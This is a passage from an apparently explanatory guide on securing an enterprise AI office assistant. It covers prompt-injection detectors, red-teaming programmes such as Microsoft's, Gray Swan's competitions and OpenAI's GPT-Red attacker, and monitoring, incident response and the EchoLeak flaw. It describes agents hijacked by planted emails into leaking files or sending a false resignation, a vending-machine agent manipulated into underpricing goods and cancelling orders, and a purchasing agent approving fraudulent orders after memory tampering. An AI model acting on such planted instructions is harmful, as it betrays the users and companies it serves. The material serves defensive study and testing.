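Prompt Guard 2's detection rate ranges from 10% to 69%, even at the same false-positive rate. ProtectAI v2 leads in the last two tests, which consist mainly of prompts rather than tool outputs. Part of its lead comes from flagging more messages of all kinds. Judging by the Singapore results, it flagged about 17% of harmless messages, compared with 5% for Prompt Guard 2.

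Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that the best detector depended on the test setting. Larger neural classifiers did best overall, but a simple model based on word counts was competitive on a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

Shire and Kim's results suggest that more training may not fix the problem of false alarms. They collected 872 harmless prompts that touched on security or AI instructions from public sources, and their best classifier flagged 31% of them. They then retrained it with 419 additional harmless examples. False alarms on prompts resembling those examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but false alarms on the public prompts hardly changed. Moving the threshold for flagging a prompt did not help much either, because the classifier gave many of the harmless prompts scores close to 1. The public prompts were a deliberate stress test, so most companies would see fewer false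 alarms, though a company's security team might not, because it writes about attacks every day.

### Few outside tests of commercial products

Liu left out commercial detectors because their models are closed. Two other studies included products from the large cloud providers, but both are weak evidence. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), by an Amazon employee working independently, reports that Microsoft's Prompt Shields flagged one of 32 attacks planted in cloud logs and Google's Model Armor flagged none. It also reports that Amazon's product does not inspect tool results. The sample was small, and all the attacks came from one specialised setting.

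Le and colleagues tested Amazon Bedrock Guardrails on 770 harmless messages and 159 attacks. They report that it caught 37.1% of the attacks and that only 7.1% of the messages it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it flagged 59 attacks and about 767 of the 770 harmless messages, which is much worse than chance. Reversed labels or a mistake in the set-up seem more likely than a product that bad, so a buyer should not rely on this result.

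Testing laboratories have started to develop public methods for evaluating products sold as AI firewalls. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) describes 24 attack scenarios and eight that check for false alarms. AMTSO, an industry body for testing standards, lists a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July in its record, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). NSS Labs announced its own method in April, covering eight areas that include prompt injection and product speed. Neither laboratory appears to have published results for individual products, so the only public detection rates for most AI firewalls come from the companies that sell them.

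### Why an unreliable filter can still be worth running

Supporters of filters reply that many of the attacks a detector faces are crude. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few templates, and even a short list of patterns can recognise repeated wording. A classifier can remove such attacks in a few hundredths of a second, before they reach the model. Anthropic's probes, which greatly reduced successful attacks in the company's coding tests, are also a kind of detector.

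Filters also improve protection when added to other defenses. Ahmed and colleagues combined pattern rules and a classifier on user input, a ranking of text by source, and a check on the model's output. Across 5,080 harmless and hostile samples and three older models, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer reduced it to 38.6%. The system added 61 milliseconds to a typical request. Its false-positive rate of 4.8% would produce about 480 false alarms a day in the earlier example, so a company would have to tune it before letting it block anything.

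Alarms are useful even when the filter doesn't block. In the example, someone looking for attacks would have to read about 107 flagged outputs instead of 10,000, and 6.5% of them would be hostile instead of 0.1%. An attacker who sends five different emails, each with a 69.4% chance of detection, has an 84% chance of getting at least one past the detector, but also a 99.7% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, but persistence still makes an attacker easier to notice if somebody reads the alarms.

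Microsoft advises customers to screen documents, emails and web pages before the model processes them, block unsafe content or pass it to a person, and include the results in their monitoring. It also connects its AI development platform to Defender for Cloud, its security monitoring product.

The case for filters is therefore strongest when the company doesn't depend on them. Having a detector or a resistant model is a poor reason to remove the approval step.

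### Choosing and tuning a detector

Published rankings transfer so badly that a company has to test detectors on its own data. For the office assistant, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect harmless tool outputs.** The company records emails, calendar entries and search results exactly as the assistant's tools return them, and people check a sample for real attacks. The collection should include difficult material such as contracts, automated notifications and the security team's correspondence.

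2. **Set a limit on false alarms.** If staff can review 20 false alarms a day and the assistants receive 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.2%. This also determines how much data the test needs. When a detector flags none of *n* harmless outputs, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3/*n*, so even a perfect result needs at least 1,500 outputs to support a limit of 0.2%.

3. **Make a shortlist.** Detectors trained on documents and tool outputs are the best candidates. The company should ask which benchmarks contributed to the training data and ignore scores on those. It should also include a short list of patterns, because a trained detector that cannot beat five patterns is not worth paying for.

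4. **Add known attacks.** In an isolated copy of the system, testers put attacks from public benchmarks into fields that outsiders can write to. They then repeat the same tool calls and label the outputs that changed, as Liu did.

5. **Correct the input format.** Liu found that removing field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default threshold, with almost no change in detection. Sheltron lets the application declare where a text comes from, and declaring τ-bench's outputs as tool results reduced its false positives from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such changes cost nothing, but they did not make a badly matched detector good at catching attacks when false alarms had to stay rare.

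6. **Choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure on the rest.** The results should include the detection rate, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tasks that the detector would stop and the delay it adds. Outputs from the same task belong in the same part, because they tend to resemble each other.

7. **Consider a judge for the alarms.** In the earlier example, a language model would have to examine 107 outputs a day instead of 10,000, so the company could afford a strong one. The judge can remove false alarms but cannot recover attacks that the detector missed, so the detector's threshold can be lower than it would be without a judge.

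8. **Log before blocking.** For the first few weeks, the detector records alarms while every output still reaches the model. The company can then see which departments and document types cause false alarms before any employee's task fails. It should repeat the test whenever the detector's version changes or the assistant gains a tool, since a new tool brings a new kind of text.

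## Red-teaming an application before and after launch

Testing a detector shows how well one layer of the office assistant works. The company has to red-team the whole assistant to learn whether a stranger's email can get past every layer and cause a leak. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team does this. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

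Red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark applies the same tests to many models, which makes the models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but it lets testers look for harms specific to one product.

### Working back from the damage

Microsoft's testers start with the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. They find that this produces more useful results than starting from a list of attack methods. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) similarly advises companies to begin with applications that are critical to the business or handle sensitive data, and to agree on objectives before testing. Legal, risk and security staff should decide together which results are acceptable and who hears about a serious finding.

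For the office assistant, the objectives might look like this:

| Harmful outcome | What the testers control | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential file leaves the company | An email from an outside address | A dummy file arrives in a test mailbox outside the company |
| An employee pays a fraudulent invoice | An invoice attached to an email | The summary calls the invoice routine, although its bank details differ from those on file |
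| An employee misses a deadline | A marketing email | The assistant marks an urgent message as read and leaves it out of the summary |
| A colleague acts on a false request | A shared document | The assistant sends a message that the employee did not ask for |

A program can check most of this evidence, but a person has to read the summary of the invoice.

The testers then need permission from everyone whose systems they will attack, which may include separate suppliers of the assistant's model, mail service and file store. OpenAI's developer guide, *Red teaming*, tells users of its testing service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. OWASP adds that the plan should cover logging, the handling of data afterwards, and deconfliction, which means making sure that security staff can tell the test from a real attack.

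### Testing more than the model

OWASP divides red-teaming into four layers. Testers examine the model, then the prompts, filters and retrieved documents around it, then the rest of the software and its suppliers, and finally how people and other agents use the application.

A Microsoft red team tested an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated video component, through which a malicious file could give an attacker access to internal systems. Testers who only wrote prompts would have missed this ordinary software flaw. The developers updated the component and moved it to an environment without network access. Testing only the model can also produce false alarms, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product.

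For applications with deep connections to a company's other systems, OWASP suggests an assumed-breach test, in which testers start from the position of an attacker who has already got in. This puts into practice David C's thought experiment, in which the attacker can use the model's tools directly. On the office assistant, a tester could operate the tools as if the model had followed the instructions in a malicious email, and try to send the dummy file to an outside address. If the mail server has a fixed rule against this, a few attempts are enough to confirm that the rule works. The testers don't need to find an email that works on the model, and the result still holds when the company changes models, as long as the permissions and the rule stay the same.

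### Recording, repairing and testing again

The same attack may fail once and succeed the next time, so OWASP recommends judging results against statistical thresholds instead of a single pass or fail. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. For each attack on the office assistant, testers should record the exact input, the model version, the settings and permissions, every tool call, and the number of attempts, including failures, so that they can calculate a success rate.

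The number of repetitions matters most after a repair. If an attack works half the time and the repair does nothing, the attack would still have a 50% chance of failing in a single retest, which would make the repair look successful. The chance of the attack failing in ten retests in a row is only about one in 1,000.

Microsoft's red team finds weaknesses, and product teams repair them. Several rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft calls break-fix cycles, make a system harder to attack, though a repair can also introduce a new weakness. OWASP recommends retesting after every fix and at regular intervals. The office assistant should also be retested whenever it gets a new model version, tool, permission or system prompt, since each can invalidate earlier test results.

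Each retest should replay attacks that worked before, to check that repaired faults have not returned, and give testers some time to try new ones. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation experimented with hijacking agents through planted instructions. NIST concluded from these experiments that evaluations have to adapt, because red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks.

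### What expert testers and public competitions find

Skilled people are best at combining weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers extracted private user data from an application by combining several steps, including prompt injections they wrote by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model. People also need to judge the results, because a language model can recognise hate speech in a reply but is less reliable at deciding whether medical or cybersecurity advice is dangerous.

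But expert testing is slow and expensive, so a team can examine only a small share of the possible attacks. Public competitions bring in more people. Gray Swan ran one of the first large competitions for agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan reports that contestants made more than 2 million attempts in a month against 50 agents using models from ten developers, and successfully attacked every one.

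Gray Swan later ran another competition with the partners from its shared benchmark, and this one produced more detailed results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for prizes worth $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools, and one of them is the source of the missed deadline in the table above. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

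Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, attacks succeeded most often when models used tools such as email, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked. This is compatible with Anthropic's tests, where some scenarios withstood hundreds of attempts. All the successes against Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and contestants could keep reusing what had worked in those.

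The results also show that a defender learns most from attacks on strong models. Gray Swan replayed 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. It also replayed attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B, and none of them worked on Opus 4.5.

A competition is less informative about any one company's application, because the organisers choose the scenarios and contestants decide where to spend their time. A few people can also have a large influence on the results. Four of the five most widely successful families of attack each came from a single contestant. Contestants had information that real attackers seldom have, since they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, but they could not adjust an attack over several turns.

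Results also go out of date quickly because model developers change their products so often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also announces a bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents, which would be closer to what customers use.

### Scanners and a study of 15 models

A scanner is a program that sends many test prompts to an application and scores the replies. Microsoft publishes one toolkit, PyRIT, as open source, and OpenAI directs developers to another, Promptfoo, in its guide. PyRIT can vary a prompt, run an attack over several turns and repeat it enough times to estimate how often it succeeds. Microsoft's team added automated tools to its manual testing because it had too many products to test by hand.

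Scanners are cheap enough to run after every change, so they suit retesting. Their coverage depends on what the company connects them to. A scanner that sends prompts only through the office assistant's chat window tests for jailbreaks and direct injections but would miss an attack that arrives by email. TechRepublic therefore advises companies to test connectors, document retrieval, uploads and browsing as well as the model. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers cannot tell whether a testing firm examines how a system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

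Large automated studies show how much the choice of tests affects the result. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and also made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

Depending on the model, the attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. A company that relied on the single-prompt rates would have badly underestimated the risk from a persistent user of either of those two models.

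But the rates did not always rise. Amazon's Nova Lite did about 35 percentage points better in conversations. This could hardly have happened if the conversations had only given attackers more chances to use the same attacks, so the two tests must also have differed in content. They measure different weaknesses, so neither can replace the other.

Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its rate in conversations by about 45 points. Extended thinking also made a large difference for Opus 5, so a change to this setting is another reason to retest.

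Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from the conclusion that models need more testing and protection. Conley and Chang acknowledge the study's main limitation, which is that it tested models without the system prompts, filters and other software of a finished product. The study also dealt largely with forbidden content, so it is more relevant to a public chatbot than to an assistant that reads email.

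PromptArmor's benchmark of business tasks is closer to the office assistant's situation, though it too comes from a vendor. Across 22 models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 33.3%, about nine times its rate in OpenAI's own test of indirect injection. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so both figures can be accurate.

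### OpenAI's trained attackers

Scanners mostly use attacks that people have already thought of. In an earlier account of its red-teaming, OpenAI observed that automated attackers tended to either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work. It has since trained language models to attack its products.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company built for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behaviour more likely. For each attack, the process has three stages:

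1. The attacker proposes text to plant in something the agent will read.
2. A simulator runs the agent on that text and returns a record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise its proposal. It can repeat the simulation several times before it commits to a final version.

The attacker learns more from each attempt than it would from a bare success or failure, because it sees where the agent hesitated or went wrong. OpenAI reports that the attacker found harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and strategies that did not appear in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

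OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, and in December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a version trained this way. It also used the findings to change its monitoring, the safety instructions the model receives and the surrounding system. OpenAI can also have the attacker imitate techniques observed in real attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger successor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training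 runs, which follow a model's initial training.

GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which had much lower failure rates in the model comparison above.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could also handle unfamiliar situations by rebuilding the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side had. If the human attacks came from the original competition, the comparison favours GPT-Red, because contestants could choose among 13 anonymous models and could attack GPT-5.1 only in the last stage.

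The gap is still large enough to affect how we should read the competition's figures. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, because contestants knew more about their targets than real attackers would. The bound holds only for attackers about as skilled and persistent as the contestants, and GPT-Red appears to have been considerably better at attacking than they were.

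OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

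This result comes from one agent with three goals, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. It does show that an automated attacker can prepare on a copy and then break the real system. It also suggests repairs that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as a fixed rule to prevent the agent from selling anything below cost or cancelling someone else's order.

### What an ordinary company lacks

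OpenAI says that full access to its models, detailed knowledge of its defences, and computing power give it an advantage over outside attackers. Its in-house attackers can also read the target's reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders. An enterprise that rents a model through a cloud service usually has none of this access. It can observe what the office assistant does, but not what happens inside the model, and it cannot retrain the model when it finds a weakness.

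Other companies cannot use OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to keep it internal. This is a reasonable precaution, since criminals could use it as easily as defenders could.

Good collections of attacks are also hard to obtain. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models and gives the full set to the British and American government institutes. It has published only 95 attacks, which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models in the competition. A company whose assistant runs on a leading closed model would learn almost nothing if all 95 failed. However, Gray Swan has made its testing software public and offers to run the full benchmark on request.

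The enterprise does have some advantages. It knows which files are confidential, who may approve a payment and what its staff will believe. It can build a test copy of the assistant, as OpenAI did with the vending machine, and fill it with dummy data. It also controls the permissions, so it can repair a fault by removing a tool or adding an approval step without waiting for a new model. A company with limited money should therefore spend it on testers who understand its systems and let the model's developer do most of the searching for new ways to deceive the model.

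### What 200 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers send 200 malicious emails to the copy of the office assistant and none causes a leak. If each attempt independently has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance that all 200 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates such as 1%.

A success rate of 1.5% would be serious, because an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To support an upper limit of 0.1% on that rate, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

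Dividing the attempts among several scenarios weakens the limit further for each one. With 20 attempts in each of ten scenarios, any single scenario could have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attempts are also rarely independent, as Gray Swan's automated tests showed, so 200 variations on one idea may reveal little more than a few would.

Above all, the calculation applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, against the version they tested. VentureBeat reports, for example, that Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in computer use, even with 200 attempts. In coding, the attack success rate against the same model rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63.0% within 100. But contestants in Gray Swan's public competition did succeed against the model in computer use, in 1.1% of attempts. The model used extended thinking in the automated test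 but not in the competition, and the scenarios were different, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

Some testers report how much effort a successful attack would take instead of how often attacks succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no such jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models in the study. Stating a cost makes it clear that a richer or more skilled attacker might still succeed. An enterprise could similarly report how many days its testers spent, what they knew and which tools they had.

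### Whether red-teaming can establish security

Critics object that a red team can find weaknesses but can never prove that none remain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the choice of threats and tools limits what testers can find. It compares them to a team testing a bank's security with lockpicks, who will learn about the doors but may learn little about whether staff can be tricked. If the bank worries more about its staff, a good result gives it a false sense of security.

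The objection is correct. Stronger attackers have repeatedly broken AI models and scenarios that withstood weaker attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are professional red-teamers, also say that securing AI systems will never be complete. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and hope that better engineering will largely contain prompt injection, as it has buffer overflows, a type of memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s.

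Even an incomplete red-teaming exercise can find real weaknesses for a company to fix, though it cannot certify that an application is secure. How much the company gains depends on the fix. If a malicious email makes the office assistant leak a file, adding the email's wording to a filter stops that email and close copies. Requiring employees to approve messages to outsiders also protects against emails that the testers never thought of, as long as employees read what they approve.

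Repeated tests can also measure whether a defence has improved, provided that the attacks and the number of attempts stay the same. A fall in the success rate from 40% to 4% will usually show up in a few dozen attempts before and after the change. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes more than 1,000 attempts each time, so a smaller test may show no difference even if the defence has improved.

Before launch, the company can therefore divide the outcomes on its list into those it could tolerate occasionally and those it could not. An occasional poor summary may be tolerable if employees check invoices in another way, so measuring how often it happens is enough. No realistic number of failed attack emails could show that the model will never cause an intolerable outcome, such as a leaked customer database, so the company needs a limit outside the model to prevent it and an assumed-breach test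 to confirm that the limit holds.

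## Monitoring live applications and repairing reported flaws

An assumed-breach test can confirm that the mail server blocks any attempt to send a customer database to a stranger. Once the office assistant is in use, the company also needs to know when the assistant makes such an attempt, because a blocked message may be the only sign of an attack. No fixed rule prevents the assistant from writing a misleading summary, so an investigator who suspects one has to rely on the assistant's records.

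### What to record

David C advises designers to work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want, and what normal use looks like. The log should then record enough information to identify suspicious activity. This information may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

To tell theft from ordinary work, an investigator needs both the file server's log and a record of what led the model to request the file.

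| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Full model input, with the origin of each part | Which emails and documents the model had processed before it acted |
| Full model output | Whether a summary was false or a reply contained private data |
| Tool calls and their results | Which files the assistant opened and whom it wrote to |
| Authorisation decisions | Which rule or person allowed or refused each action |
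| Failed calls | What the assistant attempted without success |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and permissions | Whether testers can reproduce the event |

Failed calls deserve special attention. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a company that responds to failed calls could catch the attack early. For example, days before an attack works, the assistant might request a file that doesn't exist, then try to write to a blocked address.

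Attacks don't cause most failures, however. Suppose the company's assistants make 10,000 tool calls a day and 2% fail, mostly because a login has expired or someone has moved a file. That makes 200 failures a day, which is too many to investigate. If only 5% of them are calls that a security rule blocked, an analyst can read all ten, but the log has to record why each call failed so that the analyst can find them.

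This early warning also depends on the attacker practising on the application being monitored. OpenAI's automated attacker practised on a simulation before it attacked the real vending-machine agent, and a criminal can subscribe to the same commercial assistant as the victim and practise there. Failed calls are a better warning for an assistant that the company built itself, because outsiders have no copy to practise on.

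### Storage, privacy and how long to keep logs

Full logs are bulky because an agent resends the whole text to the model after every tool call. Suppose a task takes five model calls, and the text starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 4,000 with each call. The log would contain 60,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are not repeats. At about four bytes per token and 2,500 tasks a day, the company would store 219 gigabytes a year, or 73 if it saved each piece of text once and referred back to it. Either amount is cheap to store, but searching it can cost far more because log-analysis services often charge by volume and someone has to read the results.

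Privacy is the harder problem. A complete log of an email assistant duplicates much of the company's correspondence, including medical details, complaints about managers and messages from outsiders who don't know that the company uses an assistant. It may also contain passwords. An attacker who got into the log might not need to deceive the assistant. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require a company to have a purpose for keeping personal data and to delete it when that purpose ends.

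A company can reduce these risks by removing passwords before storage, encrypting the text and requiring investigators to record a reason before opening it. It can also delete the full text sooner than the record of who called which tool and when.

Deleting logs too early can prevent a company from finding out whether attackers exploited a flaw. Researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June. If a similar flaw affected the office assistant, a company that kept full text for only 30 days could not check whether anyone had exploited it in the preceding months. Keeping tool-call records for a year and full text for a shorter period is a reasonable compromise, but investigators may then learn that the assistant sent a message without learning why.

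### How an alert reaches the security team

Many large companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks on all the company's systems. Its software collects logs from laptops, mail servers and login services, applies rules to them and queues the resulting alerts. The developers of the office assistant can send its logs to the same software, so that an analyst can see that the assistant opened an unusual file minutes after a suspicious email arrived.

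Combining signals also makes alerts more accurate. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 107 tool outputs a day, of which only seven were real attacks. The team could record every flag but raise an alert only if the assistant then tried an action that the employee's request did not explain. This rule would miss some attacks, particularly those that only change a summary.

An analyst used to network addresses and file names may not know what to do with a page of model output. A useful alert therefore shows what the employee asked for, what the assistant tried to do, which outside text it had processed and which control responded. The alert should also let the analyst suspend the assistant.

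Alerts can contain the attacker's text. If the team uses a language model to sort alerts, an instruction planted in one could reach that model too, as Shah's tests with attacks in cloud logs suggest. The sorting model should not be able to close an alert or change a system.

Vendors sell products for this work as "AI detection and response", a name modelled on endpoint detection and response, software that monitors programs on laptops and servers. These products typically collect prompts, replies, tool calls and the identity of the user or agent behind each one. They look for known attacks, private data where it should not be, and departures from an agent's usual behaviour. Some sit between the application and the model and can block a request, while others only analyse logs. A product that monitors only the traffic to and from the model cannot confirm, for example, whether a mail server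 delivered a message.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes something a monitoring product might watch for, an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. For example, a stranger's email might lead an office assistant to a confidential file. Ravia's team, Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak and later became part of Cato Networks, developed a commercial guardrail against such violations, but Ravia gives no detection rate for it.

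### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some successful attacks involve no failed call, forbidden action or unusual recipient. For example, an attacker's email may cause an assistant to describe a fraudulent invoice as routine. The log then shows an employee asking for a summary and receiving one. It contains both the email and the false summary, but nobody will find the error without comparing them.

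When data leaves through the software that displays the assistant's reply, the log of tool calls contains no outgoing message. The company would have to look for the leak in network records.

Coding agents have a similar problem because publishing text is part of their job. In a 2026 case described below, agents revealed credentials where they normally post results. A rule that flagged only connections to unfamiliar websites would have missed this.

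The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes an extreme case in which attackers altered a purchasing agent's stored memory so that it treated its approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article names neither the company nor the attackers, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests a sound remedy, which is to have the purchasing system enforce the limit itself. The first order over $10,000 would then have failed and could have raised an alert.

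Decoys can reveal some of the other attacks. The company can put a dummy file with a tempting name among its confidential documents and raise an alert whenever an assistant opens it. The alert works however the attacker worded the email, but a curious employee can also set it off. Decoys don't detect attacks that only make the assistant write a false summary.

### Responding to one suspicious email

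Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant searches for a price list and tries to send it to an unknown address, but the mail server refuses to send it. The assistant then sends a message to a supplier on the list of trusted recipients. The employee asked for none of these actions, and together they trigger an alert.

The analyst turns off the assistant's ability to search files, edit documents and send mail. The switch has to be in ordinary code, because the email may have deceived the model, which might then ignore an instruction to stop. The analyst saves the logs and does not delete any email yet. If other employees received similar messages, the analyst turns off the same tools for their assistants.

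The analyst revokes the access tokens that connect the assistant to the mailbox and file store, because they may remain valid after someone closes the chat. The company also has to replace any password or key that appeared in the text the model processed, because a thief could use it long after the assistant is safe again.

To find the source, testers read the 12 emails and two documents that the log shows the model processed before it searched for the price list. If that doesn't identify the source, they can replay the request several times in an isolated copy with dummy data, leaving out one item at a time. Once they have found the email, they search other mailboxes for copies and check whether the assistant wrote any of the email's text into a document, calendar entry or stored memory, where it could affect a later session.

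To establish what left the company, the analyst checks the mail server's log, which shows the messages it actually delivered. It delivered one to the supplier, with the price list attached. The analyst asks the supplier to delete the file and checks whether an attacker controls the supplier's account. Everything the model processed in that session may have been exposed, and the investigators shorten this list as they rule out routes by which data could have left. They should not rely on the assistant's account of what it did, because that is only more model output. If personal data left, the company may have to notify a regulator quickly. The GDPR generally allows 72 hours after a company becomes aware of a breach.

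To restore the service, the company removes the email and any copies of its instructions, issues new tokens and at first turns on only reading and summarising. Before it turns sending back on, it changes the rule that failed, perhaps by requiring approval for every attachment, even to trusted recipients.

Testers add the email, with dummy data, to the collection of tests they replay after each change. The new approval rule also needs its own assumed-breach test, which starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. Otherwise, the model might ignore this particular email after an update, and the replay would pass even if the rule had stopped working.

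### Who can repair what

The company can change its own permissions within an hour, but it cannot retrain a rented model or rewrite the software that displays a supplier's replies. If the investigation finds a weakness that would also affect other customers, the company should report it to the supplier that controls the faulty part.

Security researchers report many flaws before criminals are known to have used them. They usually contact the supplier privately, give it time to repair the flaw and then publish the details. The supplier or another authorised body may give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Companies can then use scanning programs that match these numbers to their installed software and identify what needs an update. Large suppliers such as Microsoft can assign numbers to flaws in their own products, so the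 supplier responsible for a flaw often decides whether to list it.

Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer records whether an attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do anything, and how much harm the attack could do. CVSS has no field for an attack success rate, so a prompt injection that works once in a hundred attempts could receive the same score as one that works every time.

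### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mailbox, stored files and workplace chats. According to Ravia, an attacker only had to send the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could pass private information to the attacker. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" AI vulnerability because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

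The attack could expose any text Copilot was processing, including the chat history, retrieved files, and the names of the user and organisation. Ravia reports that the attack combined several weaknesses to get past Microsoft's injection detector and its restrictions on outgoing links and images, and to avoid the source references that might have led the user to the email. Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent it.

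| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves a CVE number |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the repair |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Labs publish |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the dates of the report and the repair. Aim Labs withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers didn't have to do anything, because Microsoft runs the service and could repair it for everyone.

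The public record is brief. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence description of an "AI command injection" that could disclose information over a network. The entry does not explain what Microsoft changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair would stop a similar email that used different wording or sent the data out by a different route.

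Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, required no account or action by the user, and could expose a great deal of confidential information. Microsoft also judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and allow some tampering with data. If a company that urgently repairs only critical flaws had been responsible for this repair, its response would have depended on which score it used.

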